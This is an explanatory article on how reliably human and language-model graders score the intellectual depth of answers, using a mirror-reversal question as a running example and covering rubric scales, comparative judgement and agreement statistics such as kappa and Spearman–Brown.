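# Grading the intellectual depth of answers: how reliable human and model graders are

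## What depth is and what a reliable grade of it would be

Grading the intellectual depth of an answer means scoring how fully it brings out the reasons, distinctions and connections that matter to the question and that a weaker answer misses. The grader can be a person or a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot. Most graders use a rubric, a set of written criteria that define what each score means.

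Examiners graded depth long before computers could. The Cambridge psychologist Deborah Talmi explains in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) that markers of psychology essays value critical judgement over single correct answers. Schools grade something similar. The rubric in the College Board's *AP English Language and Composition Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary* (2025), which covers an exam for American secondary-school pupils, allots one of an argument essay's six points to "Sophistication".

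Developers of AI systems now want many such grades too. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) sets AI agents 100 research tasks from 22 fields. The agents search the web and write long reports, and a language model scores each report on comprehensiveness, "Insight/Depth", instruction-following and readability. Developers still use the benchmark. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) gives a new agent's results on it, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the grader.

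Grades also go into training. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, list improving models among the main uses of model graders. The grade serves as a reward, and the model learns to write what the grader prefers, so a grader's consistent errors affect every answer the model gives afterwards. This matters most where nobody can check the answer by experiment or proof. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, note that training depends heavily on reliable feedback, that models are typically worse at tasks without it, and that much of the work of reducing risks from advanced AI lacks such feedback.

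Despite this use, the definitions of depth give little detail. Du and colleagues describe a report with depth as one that "deeply analyzes causes, impacts, and trends, providing valuable insights", which is circular because it uses "deeply" to define depth and "insights" to define insight. Papers that borrow the benchmark reword the definition. *O-Researcher* (2026) adds novelty and requires more than collecting information, while *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) has only "depth of analysis and insightfulness". The rewording may make little difference to the scores, because the benchmark's model grader writes new detailed criteria for each task. But this leaves the definition of depth in each task largely to the grader.

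### The mirror question

An example makes the idea easier to hold than a definition does. Why does a mirror swap left and right but not up and down? Here is answer A:

> A mirror reverses front and back, not left and right. We say it swaps left and right because we imagine turning round to face ourselves, and that turn swaps our sides.

And here is answer B:

> A plane mirror forms an image by specular reflection, in which each ray leaves the surface at the same angle to the normal as it arrived. Hero of Alexandria showed in antiquity that this path is also the shortest from object to mirror to eye. Rays diverging from a point on the object continue to diverge after reflection, and the visual system traces them back to a virtual image as far behind the mirror as the object is in front of it. The image is upright, the same size as the object and free of spherical aberration, and observers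 conventionally describe it as laterally inverted. A concave mirror forms an upright image only when the object lies within the focal length.

Geometry supports the first answer. If x points to a person's right, y upwards and z towards the mirror, the mirror sends each point (x, y, z) of the body to (x, y, −z), reversing only the front-back coordinate. If the person then turns to face the same way as the image, that half turn about the vertical axis sends (x, y, z) to (−x, y, −z). Apart from position, the turned person differs from the image only in x, the left-right coordinate. *Chirality Through Classical Physics* (2020) treats the problem with matrices and gives this difference as the reason people say that mirrors invert left and right. Someone who turned head over heels instead would end up at (x, −y, −z), and would say that mirrors swap up and down.

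Nothing in answer B is false, but it could continue for ten more pages without answering the question. *Reflections in a Mirror* (Cox, 2014) points out that the optics of reflection are the same for the horizontal and the vertical. They therefore cannot explain why people treat the two directions differently.

Answer A is also disputed. The science writer Martin Gardner gave the front-and-back answer in 1964, and according to Prospect's *Reflections* (2001) philosophers have argued about it ever since. Ned Block replied in 1974 that the question has four readings, and that in two of them a mirror does reverse left and right. Don Locke then held that it does so in every relevant sense. *Exploring Non-Reversing Magic Mirrors for Screen-Based Augmented Reality Systems* (2016) supports the half of answer A about turning round, on the grounds that human bodies are roughly symmetrical from side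 to side, so people tend to believe that a rotation about the vertical axis has produced the image. Cox doubts that anyone needs to imagine a turn, because the word "Frog" held up to a mirror looks backwards without any effort of imagination, and most people are not good at rotating pictures in their heads. Cox thinks people compare shapes by keeping both of them upright, a habit that suits creatures whose heads and bodies swivel about a vertical axis.

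An answer that added this last step would be deeper than answer A, so depth comes in degrees, and on an unsettled question even specialists will disagree about which answers are deepest. They can still agree about this pair, since none of these accounts relies on the paths of light rays. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019) cites the physicist Shin-itiro Tomonaga, who argued in 1963 that neither geometric optics nor mathematics could resolve the paradox.

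### What depth is not

A grader who checks facts will find no fault in answer B, because every sentence in it is true, and might well mark answer A down for its disputed second sentence. But correctness is a different quality from depth, and some benchmarks score it separately. According to *DEER* (2025), ResearcherBench uses an expert rubric to grade the quality of insight and a second check to see whether the citations support the claims. The two qualities can't be fully separated, though. If mirrors did not reverse front and back, answer A would be worthless, because a wrong reason gets nobody closer to what matters.

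A hard question does not guarantee a deep answer. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) gives the example of a benchmark item that asks which material has a certain band gap and a certain density of dislocations. Finding out may take a specialist or a long search, but the whole answer is "gallium nitride", which leaves a grader no depth to assess. An easy question can also have a deep answer, as with the mirror question, which a child can ask.

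Completeness is harder to separate from depth, because an answer that misses the point is also incomplete. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a benchmark, ResearchQA, whose rubrics have about 7.5 items per question, covering matters such as correctness, comparison, depth of discussion and references. The score is the share of items that the answer satisfies. Suppose a rubric for the mirror question had eight items, seven about optics and one about front and back. Answer B could score seven out of eight and answer A one. If the front-and-back item carried most of the weight, answer A would score higher. A checklist is therefore a poor measure of depth when it gives a passing fact the same weight as the central point.

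The published results of DeepResearch Bench don't show clearly how well a model grader distinguishes depth from comprehensiveness. The four systems that score highest for comprehensiveness also score highest for depth, in the same order. The better systems may simply be better at both, but Chehbouni and colleagues also cite findings that model graders often conflate separate criteria, such as fluency and relevance. Lower in the table, there is some evidence that the grader distinguishes the two. GPT-4.1 with search scores about two and a half points above Perplexity's Sonar on comprehensiveness and about two points below it on depth.

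Muddled writing can hide a good idea, but a text with surface errors can still earn a high mark for thought. One of the College Board's sample essays from 2025 contains the misspellings "optamism" and "dicotomy" and received all six points.

Surface sophistication is the hardest thing to keep out of a grade for depth. It consists of the features that make a text look expert whatever its content, such as length, rare words, long sentences, references and a confident tone. Answer B has all of them. The College Board's rubric partly guards against this, since complicated language that does not enhance the argument cannot earn the Sophistication point. But a pupil can also earn the point through a consistently vivid and persuasive style, which was the reason the College Board gave for awarding it to the misspelt essay. That is a defensible rule for an English exam, but it means the Sophistication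 point does not always measure depth.

This mistake is understandable, because people who understand a subject often write more about it and use more of its vocabulary. In an ordinary pile of essays, the longer and more technical ones may well be the deeper ones. A confound is a feature like these that goes along with depth and that a grader can score in its place. A grader who relied on length alone might grade fairly well for years, until a pair like A and B turned up.

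### Agreement without validity

Reliability is how far the same answer gets the same score from another grader or on another occasion. Validity is how far the score measures depth and not something else. If ten graders each gave answer A two marks out of ten and answer B nine, and all gave the same marks again a month later, their scores would be perfectly reliable. But the scores would have no validity on this pair, because A is the deeper answer. The distinction is old. *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement* quotes Kelley's 1927 statement that the problem of validity is "whether a test really measures what it purports to measure".

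Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error, which scatters repeated scores of the same thing, as a problem of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes scores the same way each time, as a problem of validity. Averaging over more graders reduces random error because the errors tend to cancel. But if all the graders favour optical vocabulary, averaging will leave that bias in place and make the result look more trustworthy than a single mark.

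Reliability still matters because random error weakens every correlation between a score and anything else. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that a measure's reliability therefore sets an upper bound on the validity anyone can demonstrate for it. Graders who agree may be measuring depth, which graders who score at random cannot do.

Graders may be measuring something other than depth. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, says an assessment can be too narrow and leave out part of what it should cover. A rubric that looked only for causes, impacts and trends would be too narrow for the mirror question, which involves no trends and requires distinguishing what the mirror does from what people compare the image with. An assessment can also be too broad and include what Messick calls "excess reliable variance", meaning consistent differences in scores that come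 from some other trait. Because these differences are consistent, a confound that every grader shares will raise their agreement. Messick adds that what counts as irrelevant depends on what the assessor set out to measure. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas may be a distraction in a test of mathematical knowledge but a proper part of a test of "mathematical power". By the same reasoning, vivid prose should count towards a mark for writing but not a mark for depth.

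Much of the evidence offered for model graders is that they agree with human graders. In DeepResearch Bench, a typical example, the model grader matched human experts' preferences between pairs of reports 71 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other (68 per cent). Those preferences came from the experts' overall scores, so we can't tell from this figure whether the "Insight/Depth" score tracks depth. And if the experts had been people who prefer answer B, a model that also preferred it would have passed the test.

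The Cambridge team found that language models can mark consistently without matching human examiners. They had three models mark 761 undergraduate psychology essays. The models gave an essay the same or a similar mark on different occasions, and their marks were much closer to each other's than to the examiners'. Yet they put only 35 per cent of the essays from one university, and 63 per cent of those from another, in the degree class the examiners chose, and they were more sensitive than the examiners to length and vocabulary. The examiners' marks are not a perfect measure of depth either, but the models' agreement with one another does not show that they graded depth accurately.

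Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, compare a grader of this sort to a thermometer stuck at one reading. They propose testing both whether a grader keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the quality in question unchanged and whether it changes its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. In answer A, replacing "front and back" with "the axis perpendicular to its surface" should not affect the grade, but replacing it with "light and shade" should lower the grade, because that edit removes the answer's point. Chen and colleagues tested seven model graders on scientific claims, some of which went beyond their evidence, and had people decide which edits made a real difference. At settings where the graders kept their verdicts after 94.5 per cent of the harmless edits, they responded to only 31.9 per cent of the edits that mattered. These figures are for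 overclaiming and may not hold for depth. Not every model grader fails in this way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricAtlas*, built rubrics from expert financial reports and found that deleting an analysis lowered the score for it, while padding brought no detectable gain.

To judge whether a grade of depth is reliable, we therefore need to know whether graders agree more than they would by chance, whether depth is what they agree about, and whether either still holds when the answer is beyond their understanding. A physics teacher who has never met the mirror puzzle could take answer A for an evasion and answer B for the textbook account, and would have no way of noticing the mistake on their own.

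## Choosing a scale for depth

The scales available for grading the two mirror answers measure three different things. Some measure the structure of the reasoning: how many relevant points an answer makes and whether it connects them. Others measure how much expertise someone would need to write the answer. Recent benchmarks for research reports try to measure the quality of the insight. The designers of these scales use "depth" and "complexity" loosely, so it is easy to choose a scale by its name and end up measuring something else.

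### Structure of reasoning

The best-known structural scale in education is the SOLO taxonomy, which the psychologists John Biggs and Kevin Collis set out in *Evaluating the Quality of Learning* (1982). SOLO stands for "structure of the observed learning outcome", because the grader classifies the answer and not the person who gave it. There are five levels, and the mirror question can illustrate all of them:

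- Prestructural: the answer misses the point or repeats the question in other words. "Mirrors swap left and right because they show things the wrong way round."
- Unistructural: it makes one relevant point. "A mirror really reverses front and back."
- Multistructural: it makes several relevant points but doesn't connect them. "A mirror reverses front and back. Our left and right sides look alike."
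- Relational: it connects the points into an explanation, as answer A does when it uses the imagined turn to explain why people talk of left and right.
- Extended abstract: it draws out a principle that applies beyond the case. An answer at this level might add that someone who turned head over heels would say that mirrors swap up and down, so the direction people report depends on how they turn and not on the mirror.

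To apply the scale, a grader lists the points that bear on the question, checks whether the answer connects them, and then looks for a wider principle. Answer B's grade depends mostly on which points the grader lists. A grader who counts any fact about mirrors as relevant will find plenty and call the answer multistructural. One who notices that the optics are the same horizontally and vertically will call it prestructural, since the only words that address the question, "conventionally describe it as laterally inverted", just restate it. Answer A ranks higher either way, but SOLO is not purely structural, because the grader has to know what is relevant before counting anything.

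Integrative complexity comes closer to measuring structure alone. The psychologists Peter Suedfeld, Philip Tetlock and others developed this 1-to-7 scale for scoring speeches, letters and essays. A trained coder first looks for differentiation, where the writer recognises more than one reasonable view of an issue. The coder then looks for integration, where the writer relates those views to each other, for instance as a trade-off. A passage with neither scores 1, one with differentiation alone scores 3, and one with both scores 5. A 7 also requires an overarching principle that explains how the views fit together. Even scores are for passages that show only partial signs of the next level.

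Answer A would probably score 1 or 2, because it gives one account and treats the usual description as a mistake to explain. Answer B would score 1, if a coder agreed to score a plain description at all. An answer that followed Ned Block in separating several readings of the question and explained when each applies could reach 5. These scores seem reasonable, but the sentence "Physicists look to the mirror and psychologists look to the mind, and both have a case" would score about 3, more than answer A, although it explains nothing.

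The usual objection to structural scales is that complexity is not quality, and a simple answer can be the best one. In a well-known example from politics, *The Slavery Debate in Antebellum America* (1994), Tetlock, Armor and Peterson scored statements by public figures from before the American Civil War. Moderates who would have tolerated slavery in some states showed more integrative complexity than either the abolitionists or slavery's firmest defenders, though few people today would say the moderates had the better answer.

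Researchers who use integrative complexity accept the point. They reply that the score describes how someone reasons and was never meant to show whether the conclusion is right or wise. That is a good defence of the scale as a psychological tool, but it also means that nobody should use the score alone to grade depth. Teachers who use SOLO handle the problem better by deciding in advance what level a question calls for. If the whole answer is "gallium nitride", a grader has no reason to mark down a unistructural answer for not being relational.

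### Expertise needed to write the answer

For *HelpSteer*, an NVIDIA dataset for training language models, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 people rate some 37,000 model-written answers from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They define complexity as "the response's intellectual depth" and score it by the expertise needed to write the answer. An answer scores 0 if anyone with basic language skills could have written it, and 4 if only someone with deep expertise in the field could have. They include complexity because people tend to trust experts more, which is a reason to care whether an answer sounds expert, even if it is shallow.

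The human raters had different instructions, which were to judge vocabulary and sentence structure, from words that children can understand to the language of specialists. Levels 0 to 2 depend on who could understand the answer: anybody, someone with a few years of schooling, or someone who has finished high school. Levels 3 and 4 depend instead on who could have written it. Level 3 is for answers that a university student of the subject could have written but an average adult could not. Level 4 is for answers at the level of an expert, in the professional language of a lawyer, scientist, engineer or doctor.

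Answer A shows why this change matters. A twelve-year-old can follow its words, so it scores 1 by the tests for the lower levels. But an average adult who had never seen the puzzle probably could not have written it, so it would score 3 by the test for level 3. Raters who follow the instruction about vocabulary will give it the 1. They will give Answer B a 3 or a 4 because it uses the terms "specular reflection" and "spherical aberration". SOLO ranks the two answers in the opposite order.

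The examples that came with the guidelines confirm that the score depends on wording. One task was to write a two-sentence summary of a short passage about blue light. Two of the sample summaries have full marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but one has a 3 for complexity and the other a 2. The summary with the 3 includes the term "liquid crystal displays", which comes from the passage. Taken literally, a 3 means that an average adult could not have written that summary.

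Wang and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid grade level as an automatic measure of complexity. This readability formula estimates the American school grade a text is suitable for. It equals 0.39 times the average number of words per sentence, plus 11.8 times the average number of syllables per word, minus 15.59. Answer A scores about grade 5 and answer B about grade 12. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change these scores.

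*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), the next version of the dataset, keeps the scale. It still calls the attribute "complexity", but its guidelines for raters use a more accurate name, "Simple vs. Complex Language". One sample answer, a list of tips for eczema, has the top score for complexity. It names several drugs, but it also includes "Take short, lukewarm baths" and breaks off in the middle of a word.

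In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the language scale in their guidelines but numbered it from 1 to 5. They rewrote the top two levels so that every level depends on who would understand the answer. This removed the inconsistency, but also the last mention of who could have written the answer. The complexity scores seem to have been dropped, since NVIDIA's description of the data, *HelpSteer 3*, lists preferences between answers, written feedback and edits but no complexity scores. The complexity scores from 2023 and 2024 are mostly grades for vocabulary, although the original definition presents them as grades for intellectual depth.

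### Quality of insight

The benchmarks for research reports come closest to measuring depth as people ordinarily understand it. In Du and colleagues' DeepResearch Bench, the model grader first weights four criteria to suit the task. In one example, about whether to invest in suburban charging stations for electric cars, insight counts for 35 per cent and comprehensiveness for 30. The grader then writes and weights several narrower criteria under each of the four. Finally, it compares the report with a reference report and scores both from 0 to 10 on every narrower criterion. The published score is the report's weighted total divided by the sum of the two totals. A report that averages 6 against a reference that averages 8 gets 6/14, or about 43 per cent, and a report as good as the reference gets 50.

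The instructions to the grader define insight as "the depth, originality, logic, and value of the analysis and conclusions". This is more useful than the circular definition elsewhere in the paper, since a grader can at least look for gaps in the logic. However, the same instructions define comprehensiveness as "breadth, depth, and relevance", so depth counts toward both scores. That may partly explain why they tend to rise together.

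Such scores are also easy to misread. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which reuses the method, compares two reports on how the wealthiest governments invest and describes the better report's advantage as most pronounced in insight, at 7.12 points. But its comprehensiveness scores are 53.56 and 45.23, a larger gap of 8.33 points.

Other benchmarks define depth more concretely but tie it to one kind of writing. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) covers reports on company shares, and its grader checks for causal reasoning, explicit assumptions, quantified forecasts, counterpoints and implications for a decision. *FinReasoning* (2026) scores "causal depth" from 0 to 5, and a report that mistakes correlation for causation gets 0. This is a good rule for depth in general, because it gives no credit to an explanation that is elaborate but wrong. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) lists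 the use of specific numbers and percentages under "content depth", along with coverage of the critical points. Numbers are often evidence of serious work in a market report but would add nothing to an answer about mirrors.

The mirror answers' scores on an insight scale depend on the narrower criteria and their weights. Suppose a grader in the style of DeepResearch Bench writes two criteria, one for explaining why people report a swap in only one direction and one for explaining how the image forms. Answer A gets 7 and 2 out of 10, and answer B gets 1 and 9. A wins by 5.5 to 3.4 if the first criterion has 70 per cent of the weight, but B wins by 6.6 to 3.5 if the second does. A grader who doesn't see the point of the question could easily choose the second set of weights.

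The table compares these marks. The SOLO and HelpSteer marks follow the published descriptions of the levels, and the insight marks are the invented ones above.

| Scale | Answer A | Answer B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOLO (five levels) | Relational | Prestructural or multistructural | A |
| Complexity in HelpSteer (0–4) | 1 | 3 or 4 | B |
| Insight (0–10), weight on the reported swap | 5.5 | 3.4 | A |
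| Insight (0–10), weight on the optics | 3.5 | 6.6 | B |

### One score, several scores or a checklist

The simplest format for a scale is a single overall score. It is quick to use, and it lets a grader give credit for an insight that the writer of the instructions did not foresee. But it can be hard to tell from an overall score what the grader was responding to. In *HelpSteer2*, scores for overall helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94 with scores for correctness but only 0.18 with scores for complexity (a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship). The overall score was nearly a second score for correctness, so someone who wants a grade for depth has to ask for it explicitly.

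Direct scoring also did badly in the experiments on DeepResearch Bench. When Du and colleagues had the model grader score each report directly, it matched the experts' preferences in 59 per cent of pairs, compared with 71 per cent for the full method. Removing the weights from the full method barely changed the figure, but using the same fixed criteria for every task lowered it to 68 per cent, and removing the reference report lowered it to 67. Du and colleagues had noticed in early trials that a grader that sees one report at a time tends to give everything high scores, and the reference report gives it something to compare against.

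Scoring each criterion separately can show that a report is thorough but shallow, or the reverse. A confound such as verbosity can also have its own score. Wang and colleagues argue that a model that learns to predict verbosity separately is less likely to confuse length with quality. Separate scores work only if the grader can keep the criteria apart, and describing each level in words helps. *CompareDR* (2026) does this for every point from 1 to 5 and doesn't let the grader answer "not applicable". The grader may ask for an outside check of a fact, but only if the result could change the score on that criterion. This is a sensible way to handle the overlap between correctness and depth, because an error in the central reason should lower a grade for insight but an error in a passing detail shouldn't.

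Checklists divide the task further. *DEER* has 101 items under 25 headings and labels each item as a test of coverage or quality. ResearchRubrics, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*, pairs 101 prompts with 2,593 criteria written by experts, or about 26 per prompt. With a checklist, a grader can decide each item without judging the whole answer, and the writer of the answer can see exactly what was missing.

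Checklists have two drawbacks for grading depth. The writer of the checklist must already know the deep answer, so an answer with a better idea gets no credit for it. Items also usually test one thing each, which is a rule in the *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*. Suppose one item is "mentions front and back" and another is "mentions people imagining a turn". An answer that mentioned both but never connected them would pass both items, although it would be a level below answer A on SOLO. A checklist for depth therefore needs items about the connections, such as "uses the imagined turn to explain why people speak of left and right".

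### Comparative judgement

Graders can also do without levels altogether. In comparative judgement, a grader sees two answers to the same question and picks the deeper one. After many such choices by many graders, a statistical model turns the choices into a scale. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. The version in common use today is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer i a number θi and says that

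P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θi − θj))).

If two answers have the same θ, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as the difference grows. A computer program finds the values of θ that make the observed choices most probable. If 15 out of 20 graders (75 per cent) prefer answer A to answer B, the difference θA − θB is the natural logarithm of 15/5, about 1.1. If graders also prefer B to a third answer C by the same margin, the difference between A and C is about 2.2. The formula then predicts that 90 per cent of graders would prefer A to C, even if nobody compared them, so graders do not have to compare every pair. Developers use the same formula and people's choices to train reward models, the programs that score answers during training.

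One reason to have graders compare answers is that people find it easier than rating them. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, point out that graders then need not learn and apply exact definitions, and that comparisons can bring out fine differences that fixed levels miss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, could test the second claim because their graders rated two answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then chose between them. When the ratings were equal, the graders still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases.

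Some of that consistency may be due to chance. The graders could not call a tie, and three people who each chose at random between "slightly better" and "slightly worse" would all agree a quarter of the time. Wang and colleagues also collected up to five choices per pair and kept the three most similar, which makes chance agreement more likely. So a five-point scale probably misses some differences, but fewer than the figure suggests.

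Comparing answers in pairs takes more work as the number of answers grows. Ten answers to one question make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. The original HelpSteer used separate ratings for this reason. Graders can compare just a sample of the pairs, but they still have to read the answers. Hwang and colleagues had experts read sets of three long research reports and award gold, silver and bronze medals, and each set took 45 to 50 minutes.

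A more serious limit is that the scores are only relative. Adding 5 to every θ changes none of the probabilities, so we can tell from the scores that A is deeper than B, but not whether either is deep. If graders only compared answers to the same question, we also can't use the scores to compare an answer about mirrors with one about inflation. One remedy is to include a few answers whose depth is already known and interpret the other scores relative to theirs.

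The question graders are asked matters even more. If they pick the report they prefer overall, depth will be only part of what the scale measures. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are best suited to ranking whole systems, and that measuring a particular quality requires explicit judgements of that quality. Graders can compare reports on depth alone, but they will still be using their own definitions of depth.

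### The range of numbers

When graders give numerical scores, the range of the scale matters. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items on each of three scales, 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, which covered sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, truthfulness, summaries and open-ended answers. The students used the scales in random order, and both students and models could give fractional scores.

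Li and colleagues used an intraclass correlation to measure how closely the models' average scores matched the students'. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if the models rank the items correctly but mark all of them too high. Alignment was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. The average gap between students and models was 11.1, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent of the range, respectively.

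These differences are small next to the differences between models. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-4o reached an alignment of 0.816 with the students, while Mistral's 7B model reached only 0.596. Both models are old, and the range may affect newer ones differently. The overall figures also depend heavily on tasks that have little to do with depth. Alignment on the 0–5 scale was 0.905 for sentence similarity but 0.517 for open-ended answers, the closest of the six tasks to an essay. For those answers, alignment was highest on the 0–10 scale, at 0.570, and lowest on the 0–100 scale, at 0.470. With only 25 items per benchmark, gaps of this size could easily be due to chance, so the study is weak evidence for using 0–5 to grade depth.

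Li and colleagues found evidence that scores on different ranges are not interchangeable, so a model that gives an answer 4 out of 5 may not give it 80 out of 100. They converted each model's scores on three scales to a common range and measured how well the scores agreed. The average agreement was 0.95 for toxic language but 0.74 for open-ended answers. A benchmark that moved from marks out of 5 to marks out of 100 could therefore change its results even if the answers stayed the same.

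The study doesn't show how many levels a rubric should have, because all the graders could use fractions. A grader who used halves on the 0–5 scale had as many steps as one who gave whole marks out of 10. Someone choosing between SOLO's five levels and a mark out of ten would have to try both on their own questions.

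## Measuring how far graders agree

To test a grading scale, at least two people grade the same answers without seeing each other's scores. The simplest measure of agreement is how often their scores match. This figure is easy to misread because graders who hardly look at the answers can still match quite often, and because it isn't obvious whether scores one level apart, or a tie called by only one grader, should count as a match.

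### A worked example

Suppose Anna and Ben each sort 100 answers to the mirror question into three levels: shallow, middling and deep.

| | Ben: shallow | Ben: middling | Ben: deep | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna: shallow | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Anna: middling | 10 | 40 | 10 | 60 |
| Anna: deep | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |

The two graders give the same level to 10 + 40 + 10 of the 100 answers, so their raw agreement is 60 per cent. But they would sometimes agree even if they assigned levels at random. Each calls 20 per cent of the answers shallow, 60 per cent middling and 20 per cent deep. If they chose levels randomly and independently at those rates, both would choose "shallow" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of answers, "middling" for 36 per cent and "deep" for 4 per cent, so they would agree on 44 per cent by chance.

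Cohen's kappa measures how far the graders got from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.60 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.29.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa treats every mismatch alike, although "shallow" against "deep" is a much bigger disagreement than "shallow" against "middling". Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each mismatch by the square of the distance between the levels, so the penalty is 1 for neighbouring levels and 4 for the two extremes. Anna and Ben have 40 mismatches between neighbours and none between extremes, an average penalty of 0.40 per answer. The lotteries would produce neighbouring mismatches for 48 per cent of answers and extreme ones for 8 per cent, an average penalty of 0.48 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.80. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.80 = 0.50.

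So 60 per cent, 0.29 and 0.50 all describe the same grading. QWK usually suits an ordered scale of depth better than plain kappa, but it can overstate agreement on long scales. Two graders who always differed by one mark out of 100 would never agree exactly but could still have a QWK close to 1.

The spread of the grades matters as much as the choice of formula. Suppose Anna and Ben each put 80 answers in the middle level and 10 in each of the others. Chance agreement is now 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 66 per cent. If they agree on 70 per cent of the answers, kappa is (0.70 − 0.66) / 0.34, or only 0.12. They could, for example, agree on 66 middle-level answers but on only 2 of the 10 that each calls deep, in which case their grades would be little help in finding the deep answers. If Ben instead put every answer in the middle level without reading it, his raw agreement with Anna would rise to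 80 per cent and kappa would fall to 0.

### Averaging graders, and the ceiling on agreement

Reliability can also mean the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from error. If two graders are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between their scores equals that share.

Take a reliability of 0.50, which means that real differences and error each contribute one unit of variance. Averaging four graders leaves the real differences as they were but cuts the error to a quarter of a unit, so the reliability of the average is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the general result for k graders who each have reliability r:

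reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

Each added grader improves reliability less than the one before. If one grader has a reliability of 0.50, two reach 0.67, four reach 0.80, eight reach 0.89 and sixteen reach 0.94. The formula assumes that the graders' errors are independent, and it counts any bias they all share as a real difference between answers.

The same arithmetic limits how strongly any grader's scores can correlate with a human's. A perfect grader would give each answer its true score. A human's score is the true score plus an error, so the correlation between the two is the standard deviation of the true scores divided by that of the human's scores. If the true scores and the errors each have a variance of one, the correlation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In general, the ceiling is the square root of the reliability of the human ratings. Using the average of four such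 humans raises it to √0.80, or about 0.89.

A grader that correlates at 0.7 with one human could therefore be nearly perfect. But two of these humans would correlate at only 0.50 with each other, so a model that "matches human agreement" is about as accurate as one human and well below the ceiling. The "true score" is the average that a very large number of such graders would give, and it may not be a valid measure of depth.

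*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) similarly doesn't treat human ratings as the truth, because its three experts mostly agreed but sometimes had reasonable disagreements. It compares how closely the models agree with the median expert with how closely the experts agree with each other.

Two other common statistics are the intraclass correlation and Krippendorff's alpha. The intraclass correlation estimates the share of variance due to real differences directly from the scores. Li and colleagues used it to compare scoring ranges. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Tiny Moves* (2026) uses alpha to compare two people and a model because it works with more than two raters. Alpha can also handle missing scores, which is useful when no grader has read everything.

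A high alpha does not guarantee that the levels of a scale work properly. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-item hate speech scale. They analysed the ratings with a Rasch model, in which the log-odds of choosing one level over the level below it equal the hatefulness of the comment, minus the difficulty of the item, minus the severity of the rater, minus a threshold for that level. The thresholds should rise from level to level, but for the item on violence they were out of order, even though the models' alpha was 0.758. A Rasch analysis could also help when human examiners grade depth, because it separates the harshness of an examiner from the shallowness of the essays.

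### How much agreement studies have found

By convention, coders of integrative complexity qualify once their scores on practice passages correlate with an expert's at about 0.85. This suggests that people can learn to apply a detailed manual very consistently. But those who fall short don't go on to score anything, so the figure is a poor guide to how well ordinary graders would agree.

HelpSteer2 gives better evidence of how far graders agree in a large workforce. Wang and colleagues had at least three people from a pool of about 1,000 rate each answer, and used QWK to measure their agreement before and after a series of improvements.

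| Attribute | At first | Final data |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.548 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.428 |

Some of the improvement was real, because Wang and colleagues clarified how the guidelines applied to awkward cases. But they also kept only the three closest ratings out of as many as five, and their contractor removed raters who often disagreed with the others. They then dropped about a tenth of the answers because the helpfulness ratings were too far apart, which raised QWK from 0.706 to 0.791 for helpfulness but only from 0.416 to 0.427 for complexity. In total, they discarded around half the ratings. The 0.427 for complexity is therefore partly the result of selecting ratings that agreed, and a team that gave the same guidelines to new raters might get a figure closer to 0.293.

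The spread of the scores explains much of why agreement was lower for complexity than for helpfulness. Most answers had similar complexity scores, with a standard deviation of 0.70 on the five-point scale, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. QWK is roughly 1 minus the average squared gap between two raters divided by twice the variance of the scores, so the same gap lowers QWK more when the scores vary less. The published figures imply a typical gap of a little under one point for both attributes, so the lower QWK does not by itself show that people find complexity much harder to judge.

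Agreement is much higher when the question is narrow. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), ten annotators with PhD-level training judged whether research reports satisfied, partly satisfied or failed individual rubric items. Two annotators independently judged each of 3,695 report-item pairs, and their kappa was 0.841. This is a good reason to use checklists, but even perfect agreement on whether a report mentions spherical aberration would not show how deep the report is.

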